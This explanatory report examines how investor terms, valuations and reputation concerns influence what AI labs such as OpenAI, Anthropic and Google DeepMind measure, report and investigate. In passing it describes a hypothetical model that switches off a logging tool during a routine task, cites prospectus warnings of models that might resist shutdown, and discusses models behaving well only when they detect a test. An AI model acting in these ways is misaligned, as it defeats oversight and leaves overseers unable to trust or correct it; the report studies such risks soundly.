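# How investor pressure and reputation management shape what AI labs measure, report and investigate

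## Who decides what an AI lab tests, publishes and releases

AI labs are companies that build general-purpose AI models and sell products based on them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and Meta's AI division. Much of what the public knows about how capable or dangerous these models are comes from the labs themselves. A lab picks most of the tests, runs them, writes up the results and decides when to release the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders who work from public information usually cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

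AI labs depend on investors, who expect visible progress in return for their money, and employ communications staff to protect their reputation. Neither group runs the tests, so any influence they have passes through the people who do, or their managers.

### The people inside a lab

Job titles vary from one lab to the next, but the division of labour looks roughly like this.

| Role | Work | Earns credit for | Takes the blame for |
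|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Provide money, sometimes with votes attached | High returns | Backing a company that falls behind |
| Directors | Appoint and oversee the chief executive | Growth without scandal | Failures of oversight |
| Executives | Set budgets, priorities and launch dates | Revenue, new funding, beating rivals | Missed targets, public failures |
| Researchers | Design and train models | Higher scores, discoveries, papers | Training runs that waste computing power |
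| Safety staff | Look for dangerous behaviour, build safeguards | Catching problems early | Delays, and any harm they missed |
| Product managers | Turn models into products | Users, sales, punctual launches | Late or unpopular products |
| Lawyers | Keep the company within the law | Keeping it out of court | Fines, lawsuits, careless admissions |
| Policy staff | Deal with governments | Workable rules, officials' trust | Hostile legislation |
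| Communications staff | Handle press, public statements and reputation | Favourable coverage | Embarrassing headlines |

Safety staff have an awkward position in this table, because a delay is visible to everyone and a harm that never happened is visible to no one. Their pay complicates matters further. In December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness, who would set risk thresholds and determine when a model needs more safeguards or limits on its release. The job came with a base salary of $550,000 plus equity, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Equity means a stake in the company, so the lab pays the person who may have to recommend restrictions partly in something that restrictions can make less valuable. (A disaster would make it less valuable too, which pulls the other way.)

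Some communications staff worry about hype. Amanda Carl Pratt, who oversees a team of 15 at Google DeepMind, told Axios' *Communicator Spotlight* that industry hype keeps her up at night and that overselling the technology does nobody any good. She said her priorities include keeping the reputational lead that the lab gained from AlphaFold, its protein-structure system, and from its chief executive's Nobel Prize. A friendly profile gives some idea of the job, but it is thin evidence of what happens in the week of a launch.

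Lawyers can keep a company from commenting for reasons that have little to do with its image. When a Los Angeles Times columnist asked Anthropic about the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company declined to comment, citing the quiet-period rules that federal regulators impose around a share sale (*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026).

Investors may have few formal powers, but they have money that the lab needs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that a single share that Anthropic's founders control carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and that Google and Amazon receive shares without votes.

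### The principal-agent problem

A homeowner who hires an estate agent wants the highest price. The agent, who collects a small percentage of it, may do better by selling fast and moving on to the next house, and the owner can't easily find out whether waiting would have brought a better offer. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. One party (the agent) acts for another (the principal), their interests differ, and the principal cannot see everything the agent does or knows.

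A lab has several layers of these relationships. Shareholders rely on directors, directors on executives, and executives on the staff who ran the tests. At every level, the person in charge knows less than the person reporting. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the company's leadership briefs the board's safety and security committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, so the committee gets at least some of its information from the people it oversees.

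Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Directors of a public benefit corporation have legal room to turn down a very generous takeover offer for the public's sake, which might breach their duty to shareholders in an ordinary corporation.

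Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that being a public benefit corporation lets its directors balance the public's interests with stockholders', but doesn't make them accountable to the public or align their incentives with the public's. To address this, it created the trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that elects some of its directors. Progress towards the public purpose is also hard to measure, and in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) the company assesses itself, with closing comments from the trust. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

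### One model from training to launch

Suppose a lab is training a new model, Heron.

When a lab chooses its tests, researchers will want benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare models by a number. A high enough score gives the lab a headline result to announce to investors and the press. Tests for danger come from the safety framework, the lab's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A risk must be measurable, among other criteria, to be tracked. The same version moved persuasion out of the framework and into other company policies, so a team following the framework could finish its work without testing how persuasive Heron is.

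OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may be more suitable than evaluation before release.

A lab can also change its framework. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. OpenAI was rewriting its own framework by August but described the change as a tightening, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

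Heron now goes to the lab's own employees. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into research in a sealed environment, use by staff, and release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During staff use, an engineer asks Heron to tidy a folder and notices that it has also switched off a logging tool. She can assume this was a glitch or report it. If she reports it, somebody else decides whether it counts as an incident, how serious it is and which teams to tell. OpenAI describes a process of triage, then a search for the root cause, and an analysis of whether the company has to tell the authorities.

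AI labs sometimes follow up on problems they find. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model that could work on its own for long stretches. They ran into failures that the existing pre-launch tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

The next decision is whether to launch. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the test results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders. The panel can conclude that Heron has crossed a danger threshold, that it hasn't, or that the question needs deeper research. Its judgement is explicitly holistic, so a score alone doesn't determine its conclusion. The panel then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides. OpenAI states that leadership can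 also decide without the panel, whose members it appoints for one-year terms. The board can reverse the decision.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway.

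So at both companies, an executive who answers for revenue also decides, alone or jointly, whether a model is safe enough to release. Executives don't always use this power to speed up releases. OpenAI reports that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and acknowledges that its newer requirements slow releases down. A formula couldn't easily replace the executive's judgement, either. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic tells investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and may get them wrong.

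A system card, or model card, is the document a lab publishes with a new model to report its capabilities, safety tests and limits. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked area and its reasons for deploying, but it may redact or summarise, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic reserves similar rights for its risk reports, including for "other confidential business information", which could be read broadly. It also promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly.

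Heron's researchers may also want to publish a paper, perhaps about the logging tool. The paper first goes through publication review, the company's internal approval process for research. Reviewers can approve it, ask for changes, hold it until after the launch, or reject it. Meanwhile, communications staff draft the announcement, and somebody chooses which of Heron's scores go at the top.

### Measuring, reporting and investigating

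Pressure from investors, or worry about reputation, could affect Heron in three distinct ways, and arguments about labs often run them together.

Investor pressure or concern for reputation could change what the lab measures. Managers might cut the persuasion test for lack of time, so nobody inside or outside the company learns how persuasive its model Heron is. It could also change what the lab reports. The team might run the test and find that Heron does alarmingly well, but the system card omits the result and includes an extra paragraph about coding instead. Or it could change what the lab investigates. The engineer's note about the logging tool might go unanswered, so nobody finds out whether Heron's fault happened once or keeps happening.

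When a lab withholds a result, the record still exists, and a leaker, a court or a regulator may expose it. A test that nobody ran may leave only a line in a planning document, and the lab can truthfully say it has no evidence of a problem. If the lab neglected a warning, the person who wrote it may at least remember it. These cases need different remedies, because a law that requires labs to publish their results can't make them publish results that don't exist.

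Labs can also have innocent reasons for not testing, publishing or investigating something. They have limited staff and computing time, they withhold some findings to avoid instructing attackers, and they see far more odd behaviour than they could investigate. It is therefore much easier to show that a test is missing than to show why.

### What the evidence can show

A lab's published policies are the easiest evidence to find, but they show only which rules the company set for itself, not whether anyone followed them. Company documents are more persuasive when they contain something unflattering, because a company gains little by inventing it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 11 months on platforms its contractors used, a gap that covered 133 million exchanges, and it downgraded one of its own verdicts from February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic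 Risk Report*).

Anthropic's prospectus is good evidence of what the company was prepared to tell investors, but much weaker evidence of what its executives believe. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose the risks, and 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover them. They include harm to Anthropic's reputation, even from incidents caused by another lab's model, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Long lists of risks are normal in these filings, as the finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and they help protect a company from later lawsuits. However, thezvi read the same pages and concluded that Anthropic was playing the danger down.

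Outside reviews can help, depending on their terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers never see the reviews that a company vetoes, so it can't reassure them about reviews in general. More broadly, Brundage and colleagues point out that labs can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

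Court records are some of the best evidence of motive because they can include testimony under oath and messages that people wrote before they expected a judge to read them. However, they cover only what somebody sued over, each side picks the passages that suit it, and a complaint on its own is a list of allegations.

When a document leaks, the leaker rather than the company chooses what the public sees. Most leaked documents are never checked against a later publication, but occasionally one can be. In September 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic's prospectus, then still confidential, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* summarised the story. The public filing in October contained the same warnings, so the leak was accurate on these points.

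Employees speaking anonymously can describe what people said in a meeting that produced no document. Only the journalist knows who they are, so readers can't judge whether a grudge or a rival's job offer influenced the account. Several independent accounts that agree are much stronger evidence than one, but even they establish only what happened in one team, not how common it is.

Statistical studies that compare hundreds of published scores, or a lab's papers from before and after a policy change, can find patterns that no single insider would notice and estimate their size. But researchers can't tell from the numbers what anyone intended, and a staff shortage may explain a pattern just as well as investor pressure.

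## How investors' money becomes pressure for visible results

Investors decide how much money a lab gets, when it arrives and what has to happen first. Executives plan around those terms, so investors rarely need to ask about a particular test to influence what the lab does. Executives will try to bring about any event that a payment depends on, and if a good launch makes the company worth more, they will want good launches soon.

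The terms of investments in AI labs are often public, because listed companies have to tell their own shareholders about large deals. It is much harder to find out how the terms affected work inside the lab.

### Payment in stages

Investors often pay in instalments so that they can stop if things go badly. The company may therefore never receive money it has already planned to spend.

In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, some of it on behalf of other investors. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) scheduled $10 billion for April and up to $30 billion for December. The December payment would drop to $10 billion if OpenAI's for-profit arm did not complete a recapitalisation by the end of the year (or early 2026, in certain circumstances). A recapitalisation reorganises who owns a company and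 who has a claim on its profits. OpenAI stood to lose as much as $20 billion if it did not make this change in time.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. SoftBank reported in *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) that it had paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment on 26 December, bringing its stake to about 11%. Other investors contributed $11 billion, for a total of $41 billion.

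SoftBank's condition is strong evidence that an investor can tie money to a lab restructuring by a deadline, but weak evidence about how investors affect testing, because OpenAI could not have secured the money with a benchmark score. OpenAI may have wanted to restructure anyway, in which case the condition mostly affected the timing.

Investors can pay in instalments without attaching demands, as SoftBank's next deal shows. In February 2026 it promised OpenAI another $30 billion, subject only to "customary closing conditions" (SoftBank, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). It scheduled the money in payments of $10 billion on fixed dates, including 1 July, though a stock market listing could bring a payment forward (SoftBank, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026). Because these payments don't depend on how good the latest model is, they put little pressure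 on the people testing it.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may come closer to rewarding a technical claim. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, on terms that the companies were still negotiating. Amazon would pay $15 billion at the start and another $35 billion if OpenAI either went public or reached a milestone for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

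Amazon later filed the agreement with the regulator, but blacked out the details of a milestone. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, found that meeting this milestone could oblige Amazon to invest the $35 billion on five business days' notice. The filing therefore shows that the $35 billion is conditional, but the claim that it depends on AGI comes from unnamed people describing a draft.

If they were right, OpenAI would have a very large reason to announce AGI, but it could also get the money by going public. Companies do sometimes delay meeting the conditions for funding, and OpenAI hasn't hurried to list. It planned to put off its listing until 2027 to see how the market received Anthropic, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called going public in 2026 "ill-advised".

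### The contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI's most important commercial contract was with Microsoft, which began investing in the company in 2019 and got the right to sell products based on its technology. Under what became known as the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose these rights once OpenAI achieved AGI, but for years nobody knew how to decide whether OpenAI had reached that point.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording through OpenAI's public statements. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition may be good enough for a mission statement, but lawyers could dispute which work counts and whether the system has to do a whole job or only most of the tasks in it.

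In December 2024 The Information reported that an unpublished 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors. According to documents that OpenAI gave to investors, this came to about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the same report but presents the profit target as additional to the requirement that the AI outperform people.

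Evidence from a later trial makes the figure more plausible. In a January 2023 memo to its board, Microsoft gave a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment in OpenAI, California Insider reported from the courtroom. The target would rise with inflation, and by a further 20% a year from 2025. The memo shows that Microsoft had a number of about that size in mind, but it doesn't prove that the contract defined AGI by profit.

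Under a profit test, a model could outperform every living chemist and still fail to qualify because nobody had worked out how to make money from it. But the test made the clause harder to exploit. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, so a few impressive benchmark scores wouldn't have convincingly shown that it had met the test.

OpenAI still had considerable control because, until October 2025, it alone could decide that it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early. OODA Loop, a technology news and analysis site, summarised a press report in which people familiar with the matter said Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was sceptical that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Both men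 may have been sincere, but their views also matched their companies' interests.

The companies then weakened the incentive in two steps. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would still share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, so it would lose less from a declaration than before.

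In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and the new terms are hard to read any other way.

The clause shows how a contract can give a lab a financial interest in a scientific judgement about its own product. But OpenAI never collected on it, and no public document shows that the company changed a test or exaggerated a result because of it. The companies decided to bring in a panel and later dropped the idea altogether, which suggests that they also found the arrangement unworkable. If Amazon's undisclosed milestone does concern AGI, OpenAI had agreed to a similar financial interest shortly before it got rid of the clause.

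### Valuations that move with launches

Most of the time investors don't need a special clause, because a launch can change the value of what they own.

The best-known example is from February 2023. Google released a demonstration of Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, in which the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 8% in a day, cutting its market value by roughly $100 billion. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, so investors may have been reacting to more than the error.

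An executive could take this as a reason to test a model more carefully before showing it to anyone, or just to check the demonstration more carefully, which takes much less work.

Anthropic and OpenAI weren't listed at that time, so investors valued them through funding rounds and informal estimates, which can move as sharply as share prices. Yeni Şafak reports that estimates of Anthropic's value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August 2026 to roughly $1.5 trillion when it published its prospectus in October. Its revenue had grown by 145% in the second quarter but by only 45% in the third.

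thezvi connects the weak quarter with a rough patch in the practical quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He expected the next release, Opus 5.5, to restore growth. It is a plausible story, but prices were falling at the same time. OpenAI had made a fivefold price cut in July, and free-to-download models were only about four months behind the best paid ones. A lab can have an excellent launch in such a market and still be worth less afterwards.

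Some investors answer to investors of their own. SoftBank announced in 2025 that it would re-estimate the value of its OpenAI investment every quarter and record any change as a profit or loss. It also planned to borrow the first $10 billion from Mizuho and other banks. SoftBank can therefore report a gain when OpenAI's valuation rises, even if it sells no shares, but it has to report a loss when the valuation falls, while still owing the banks. This gives SoftBank a reason to care about how OpenAI looks each quarter as well as what it will be worth in ten years.

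### What Anthropic told investors

Once a company lists on a stock market, investors value it daily instead of occasionally. Listing also requires it to explain in writing how it makes money and what might go wrong. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US regulator on 1 June 2026. It released the public version in October, and by about 20 November it had begun its roadshow, the round of presentations to potential shareholders, according to Willison (2026).

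Wang and Soni, two Reuters journalists, read the draft in September. In it, Anthropic tells investors that new models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue. The company describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It had just released a new version of Opus, 10 days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself.

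Anthropic's public filing shows that more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Customers switch to the newest Claude because it's available, and many would presumably keep using the old one if Anthropic released nothing new for half a year, so the company wouldn't necessarily lose 80% of its revenue. But some might switch to a competitor's model, and Anthropic can't find out how many without pausing its releases.

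Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, which is nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 pace. Agreements that it has planned or can still cancel could almost double that total. It must meet the firm commitments however its business is doing. Google and Amazon, which hold shares in Anthropic, are also two of its largest suppliers, so some of the investors who want Anthropic to grow also expect payment from it.

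Google has advertising to fall back on if its models disappoint. Anthropic gets "substantially all of our revenue" from AI.

Anthropic's filing is less encouraging about safety than the company's public image suggests. In the draft, Anthropic calls its safety efforts "resource-intensive", describes the returns on them as unclear, and says it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. It doesn't disclose how much it spends on safety research. In the public version, it adds that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't adopt them. CBS News reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Wharton professor David Hsu told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

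These passages show that Anthropic expects investors to see safety as a cost with an uncertain payoff. They don't prove that it neglects safety, because prospectuses are usually gloomy. In thezvi's slightly different reading, Anthropic plays down how much it would be willing to sacrifice for safety so that it sounds like a normal company. He also thinks the filing makes clear that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use its AI to build better AI.

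By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had about $131 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year. A lab in this position doesn't need to impress investors next month to pay its staff. If it feels that it has to move quickly, the reason is more likely to be its rivals or its enormous computing bills than an investor threatening to withhold funding.

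Journalists emphasised the length of the risk warnings in Anthropic's draft filing. The draft has roughly 80 pages of risk factors in a main body of 261 pages, compared with 48 pages describing the business. SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, used about 38 pages of 277. Risk factors take up 28% of Anthropic's public filing (93 of 335 pages), compared with 31% of the draft, but this doesn't show that Anthropic weakened the warnings, because the draft's total counts only the main body. Page counts are also a bad measure of candour. Anthropic says in one sentence of the draft that a model's awareness of being evaluated significantly limits the company's ability to assess its safety, and that sentence is more revealing than several pages about hackers.

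The prospect of a stock market listing also affects employees. DeepMind staff told Fortune that some colleagues were leaving for labs that hadn't yet gone public, hoping that shares in those labs would make them rich. A researcher who moves for that reason has a personal financial stake in the next launch, even without pressure from investors.

### Missed deadlines at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has no outside investors of its own. It belongs to Google, whose managers can change its leadership when they are unhappy with it, as they did in August 2026.

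Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports what led up to this, drawing on interviews with three current employees and a former one. In May Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its annual conference and promised to release it in June. It missed three deadlines, including that one and another in mid-July. By August it had released several smaller models, but the strongest ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on an index by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company.

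On 5 August Google announced that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would step down as chief executive and become chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations without the title of chief executive, and he reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left the company along with several other prominent researchers.

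The reasons for those changes are not public. Three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously, described a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California and a loss of independence for the lab. One thought the trouble with the models might have sped up the shift, since Google usually responds to underperformance with a huge reorganisation. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis was taking on an expanded role in science and long-term strategy, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

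Even the engineers' account isn't about safety. None of them claimed that Google cut a test, and Google accepted months of embarrassment rather than release a model that wasn't ready. But other managers in the industry could see that a lab had missed its deadlines and that its chief executive had then lost his job title. They may have drawn a conclusion from this, rightly or wrongly.

An engineer blamed the delays on a decision in the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, and neglected coding. Coding performance is about as easy to measure as anything in AI, but Google appears to have neglected it because other visible goals seemed more urgent. Work that produces no score is even more likely to be neglected in favor of such goals.

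### The multitask problem

Rewards for measurable work tend to draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. Economists call this the multitask problem. A school that pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, for example, will get higher scores, and possibly less of everything that isn't on the test. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of the problem in 1991, partly to explain why employers so often pay a flat salary instead of rewarding whatever they can count.

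In a simplified version, the team building Heron, the imaginary model, can work on two things. It puts effort e1 into work that investors can see, such as raising Heron's coding score, and effort e2 into work that they can't see, such as finding out why Heron switched off a logging tool.

Each unit of visible effort brings the team a reward of a, and each unit of invisible effort brings b. Here b stands for all the reasons people have to do work that nobody sees, such as conscience, professional pride and the wish to avoid a disaster.

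Effort also has a cost:

cost = ½(e1² + e2²) + g × e1 × e2

The squares mean that each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. The number g measures how much the two tasks interfere with each other, and is 0 if they don't. If g is positive, the more the team does of one task, the harder the other becomes, because both use the same people, the same computers and the same few weeks before the launch.

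The team chooses the efforts that leave it with the most reward after subtracting the cost. At that point, one more unit of either kind of work brings in exactly as much as it costs:

a = e1 + g × e2

b = e2 + g × e1

Solving these two equations gives:

e1 = (a − gb) / (1 − g²)

e2 = (b − ga) / (1 − g²)

The minus sign in front of ga is the multitask problem. When the reward for visible work goes up, invisible work goes down, even though b hasn't changed. With g = 0.5 and b = 1, the numbers are:

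| Reward for visible work (a) | Visible effort (e1) | Invisible effort (e2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, the team has stopped looking into the logging tool. Nobody told it to, and its members care about safety exactly as much as they did in the first row. They are so busy with the coding score that even the first unit of safety work would cost them 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is all they would get out of it. (If a rises above 2 the formula gives a negative effort, but in practice e2 just stays at zero.)

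One remedy is to raise b. With a at 2, increasing b from 1 to 1.5 brings invisible effort back to 0.67. But it's difficult to pay people more for something you can't observe, so Holmström and Milgrom suggest paying less for the visible work, as a flat salary does. Another option is to give the two tasks to different people, as labs do when they set up safety teams. This helps, but the safety team still needs computing time and still needs the launch delayed until it finishes.

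The model makes several assumptions that may not hold in a real lab. It assumes one team makes one decision, whereas a lab has a hierarchy of people who disagree. It also assumes that rewards rise linearly, with no bonus for coming first. This version leaves out luck and risk aversion, both of which matter in the original. Because it covers only what people work on, it can help explain why a lab doesn't measure or investigate something, but not why it would hide a result it already has.

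The most important assumption is that g is positive. If safety work instead makes the visible work easier, perhaps because a model that follows instructions properly is also better at coding, then g is negative and the result reverses. With g = −0.5 and b = 1, raising a from 1 to 2 increases the invisible effort from 2 to 2.67. Much of the disagreement between labs and their critics is about whether g is positive or negative, although neither side describes it that way. No lab publishes a value for g, and it probably differs between kinds of safety work.

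### Computing power for safety

Computing power is a reasonable way to test this model of investor pressure, because labs can measure it and never have enough. They can't use the same chip to train Heron and check it for dangerous behaviour at the same time.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to keep AI under control once it became smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 it disbanded the team. Both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company that month, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, Fortune reported that the team never got the promised computing power.

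The multitask model would predict this. OpenAI made a promise about invisible work, the rewards for visible work rose sharply after ChatGPT's success, and the invisible work reportedly received less than promised. But outsiders can't tell how far short the company fell without OpenAI's usage records. Leike knew a great deal about the issue, but he had just resigned over it and was hardly neutral.

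Employees may not have been able to check either. A former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were so compartmentalised that they could never really tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. If employees couldn't see whether the work was done, investors couldn't have rewarded the company for doing it.

OpenAI also moved people from safety work to other projects. In July 2024 it removed Aleksander Mądry as head of its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, and The Information reported that it had reassigned him to AI reasoning. By April 2025 his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role to work on healthcare applications. In both cases a head of safety testing went to work on something the company could sell, though two job changes are a small sample. OpenAI said that it had distributed preparedness work across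 several teams and consolidated its governance, and that Candela had been closely involved in writing the new safety framework. Candela sounded delighted to be writing code again.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July had gone to safety work, as Wang and Soni report. Comparing this figure with OpenAI's 20% can't establish whether safety's share has fallen, because OpenAI's figure was a promise about the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Labs have grown so quickly since then that 20% of the 2023 amount would be a small fraction of what OpenAI uses today. Anthropic's figure is a measured share of current use and covers only research, so it leaves out the computers that answer customers' questions.

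The 6% figure has limits too. Anthropic decided what counted as safety work, and the share would look smaller in a week with a big training run. Safety research may also need less computing power than training, because much of it is designing experiments and reading models' output. A lab could have a fifth of its researchers working on safety and still use only 6% of its computing power for it.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a number that critics were certain to call too low. But we can't tell from one week's figure whether investors' money has pushed the share down. To show that, a lab would have to publish the same figure, defined the same way, for several years before and after a large funding round or stock market listing.

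### Whether customers pay for reliability

Anthropic says in its draft prospectus that it believes building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". If the market does, investors who want growth should want safety too, and g is negative after all.

A bank won't give an AI access to its accounts if the AI occasionally invents transactions. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that free-to-download models processed more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, but that Anthropic still collected nearly two-thirds of the spending there, according to Yeni Şafak. Customers were willing to pay extra for Claude. They may have been paying for reliability or for a more capable model, and we can't tell which from the figures. thezvi's account of Anthropic's weak quarter also includes problems with data retention in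 its Fable model, an issue that customers care about and benchmarks don't measure.

Anthropic has also turned down business on principle. In 2026 it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, while OpenAI, Google and others signed agreements with the Pentagon. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products. A few months later, investors were still discussing a valuation of more than $1 trillion. This is good evidence that investors will tolerate an expensive principle, at least in a company growing this fast. But the refusal made headlines around the world, so it is weaker evidence of how investors treat decisions that get little publicity, such as running one more test.

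Customers can only reward the kinds of reliability they notice. They find out quickly if a model crashes, makes up facts or deletes their files, and they can take their money elsewhere. But they have no way to notice that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, or that it behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. Customers therefore reward labs for preventing these problems only after a disaster, if at all.

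Insurance normally encourages precautions before anything goes wrong. A building owner has a reason to install sprinklers if the insurer charges less for a building that has them, and an insurer could likewise charge a careful lab less than a careless one. But Anthropic warns investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, however large the damage to everyone else. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, thezvi notes that the two investments would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

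## How benchmark scores are selected for announcement

Investors and customers see the score a lab announces, but usually not the other scores it could have announced. A lab that measures a model in several ways and publishes the most flattering result gets a better headline score without improving the model. This takes much less effort than the visible work in the multitask model, which does improve something.

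### Ways to raise a score

Suppose Heron's researchers want a higher score on a mathematics benchmark. They can train several versions of the model and enter the best one, or try several prompts and keep the one that works best. They can also let Heron attempt each problem repeatedly and count the problem as solved if any answer is right. If Heron has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 89% chance of solving that problem at least once in ten attempts. The researchers can also give Heron more computing power or a better harness, the software that passes a model its tasks and manages its notes and tools.

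A harness can greatly change a model's score. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tests models on puzzles and games they haven't seen before. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. With the standard harness and low reasoning effort, it scored 17.5%. The 99.9% is a real result and possibly the more useful one for a customer who has those features, but it isn't comparable with a rival's score on the standard harness.

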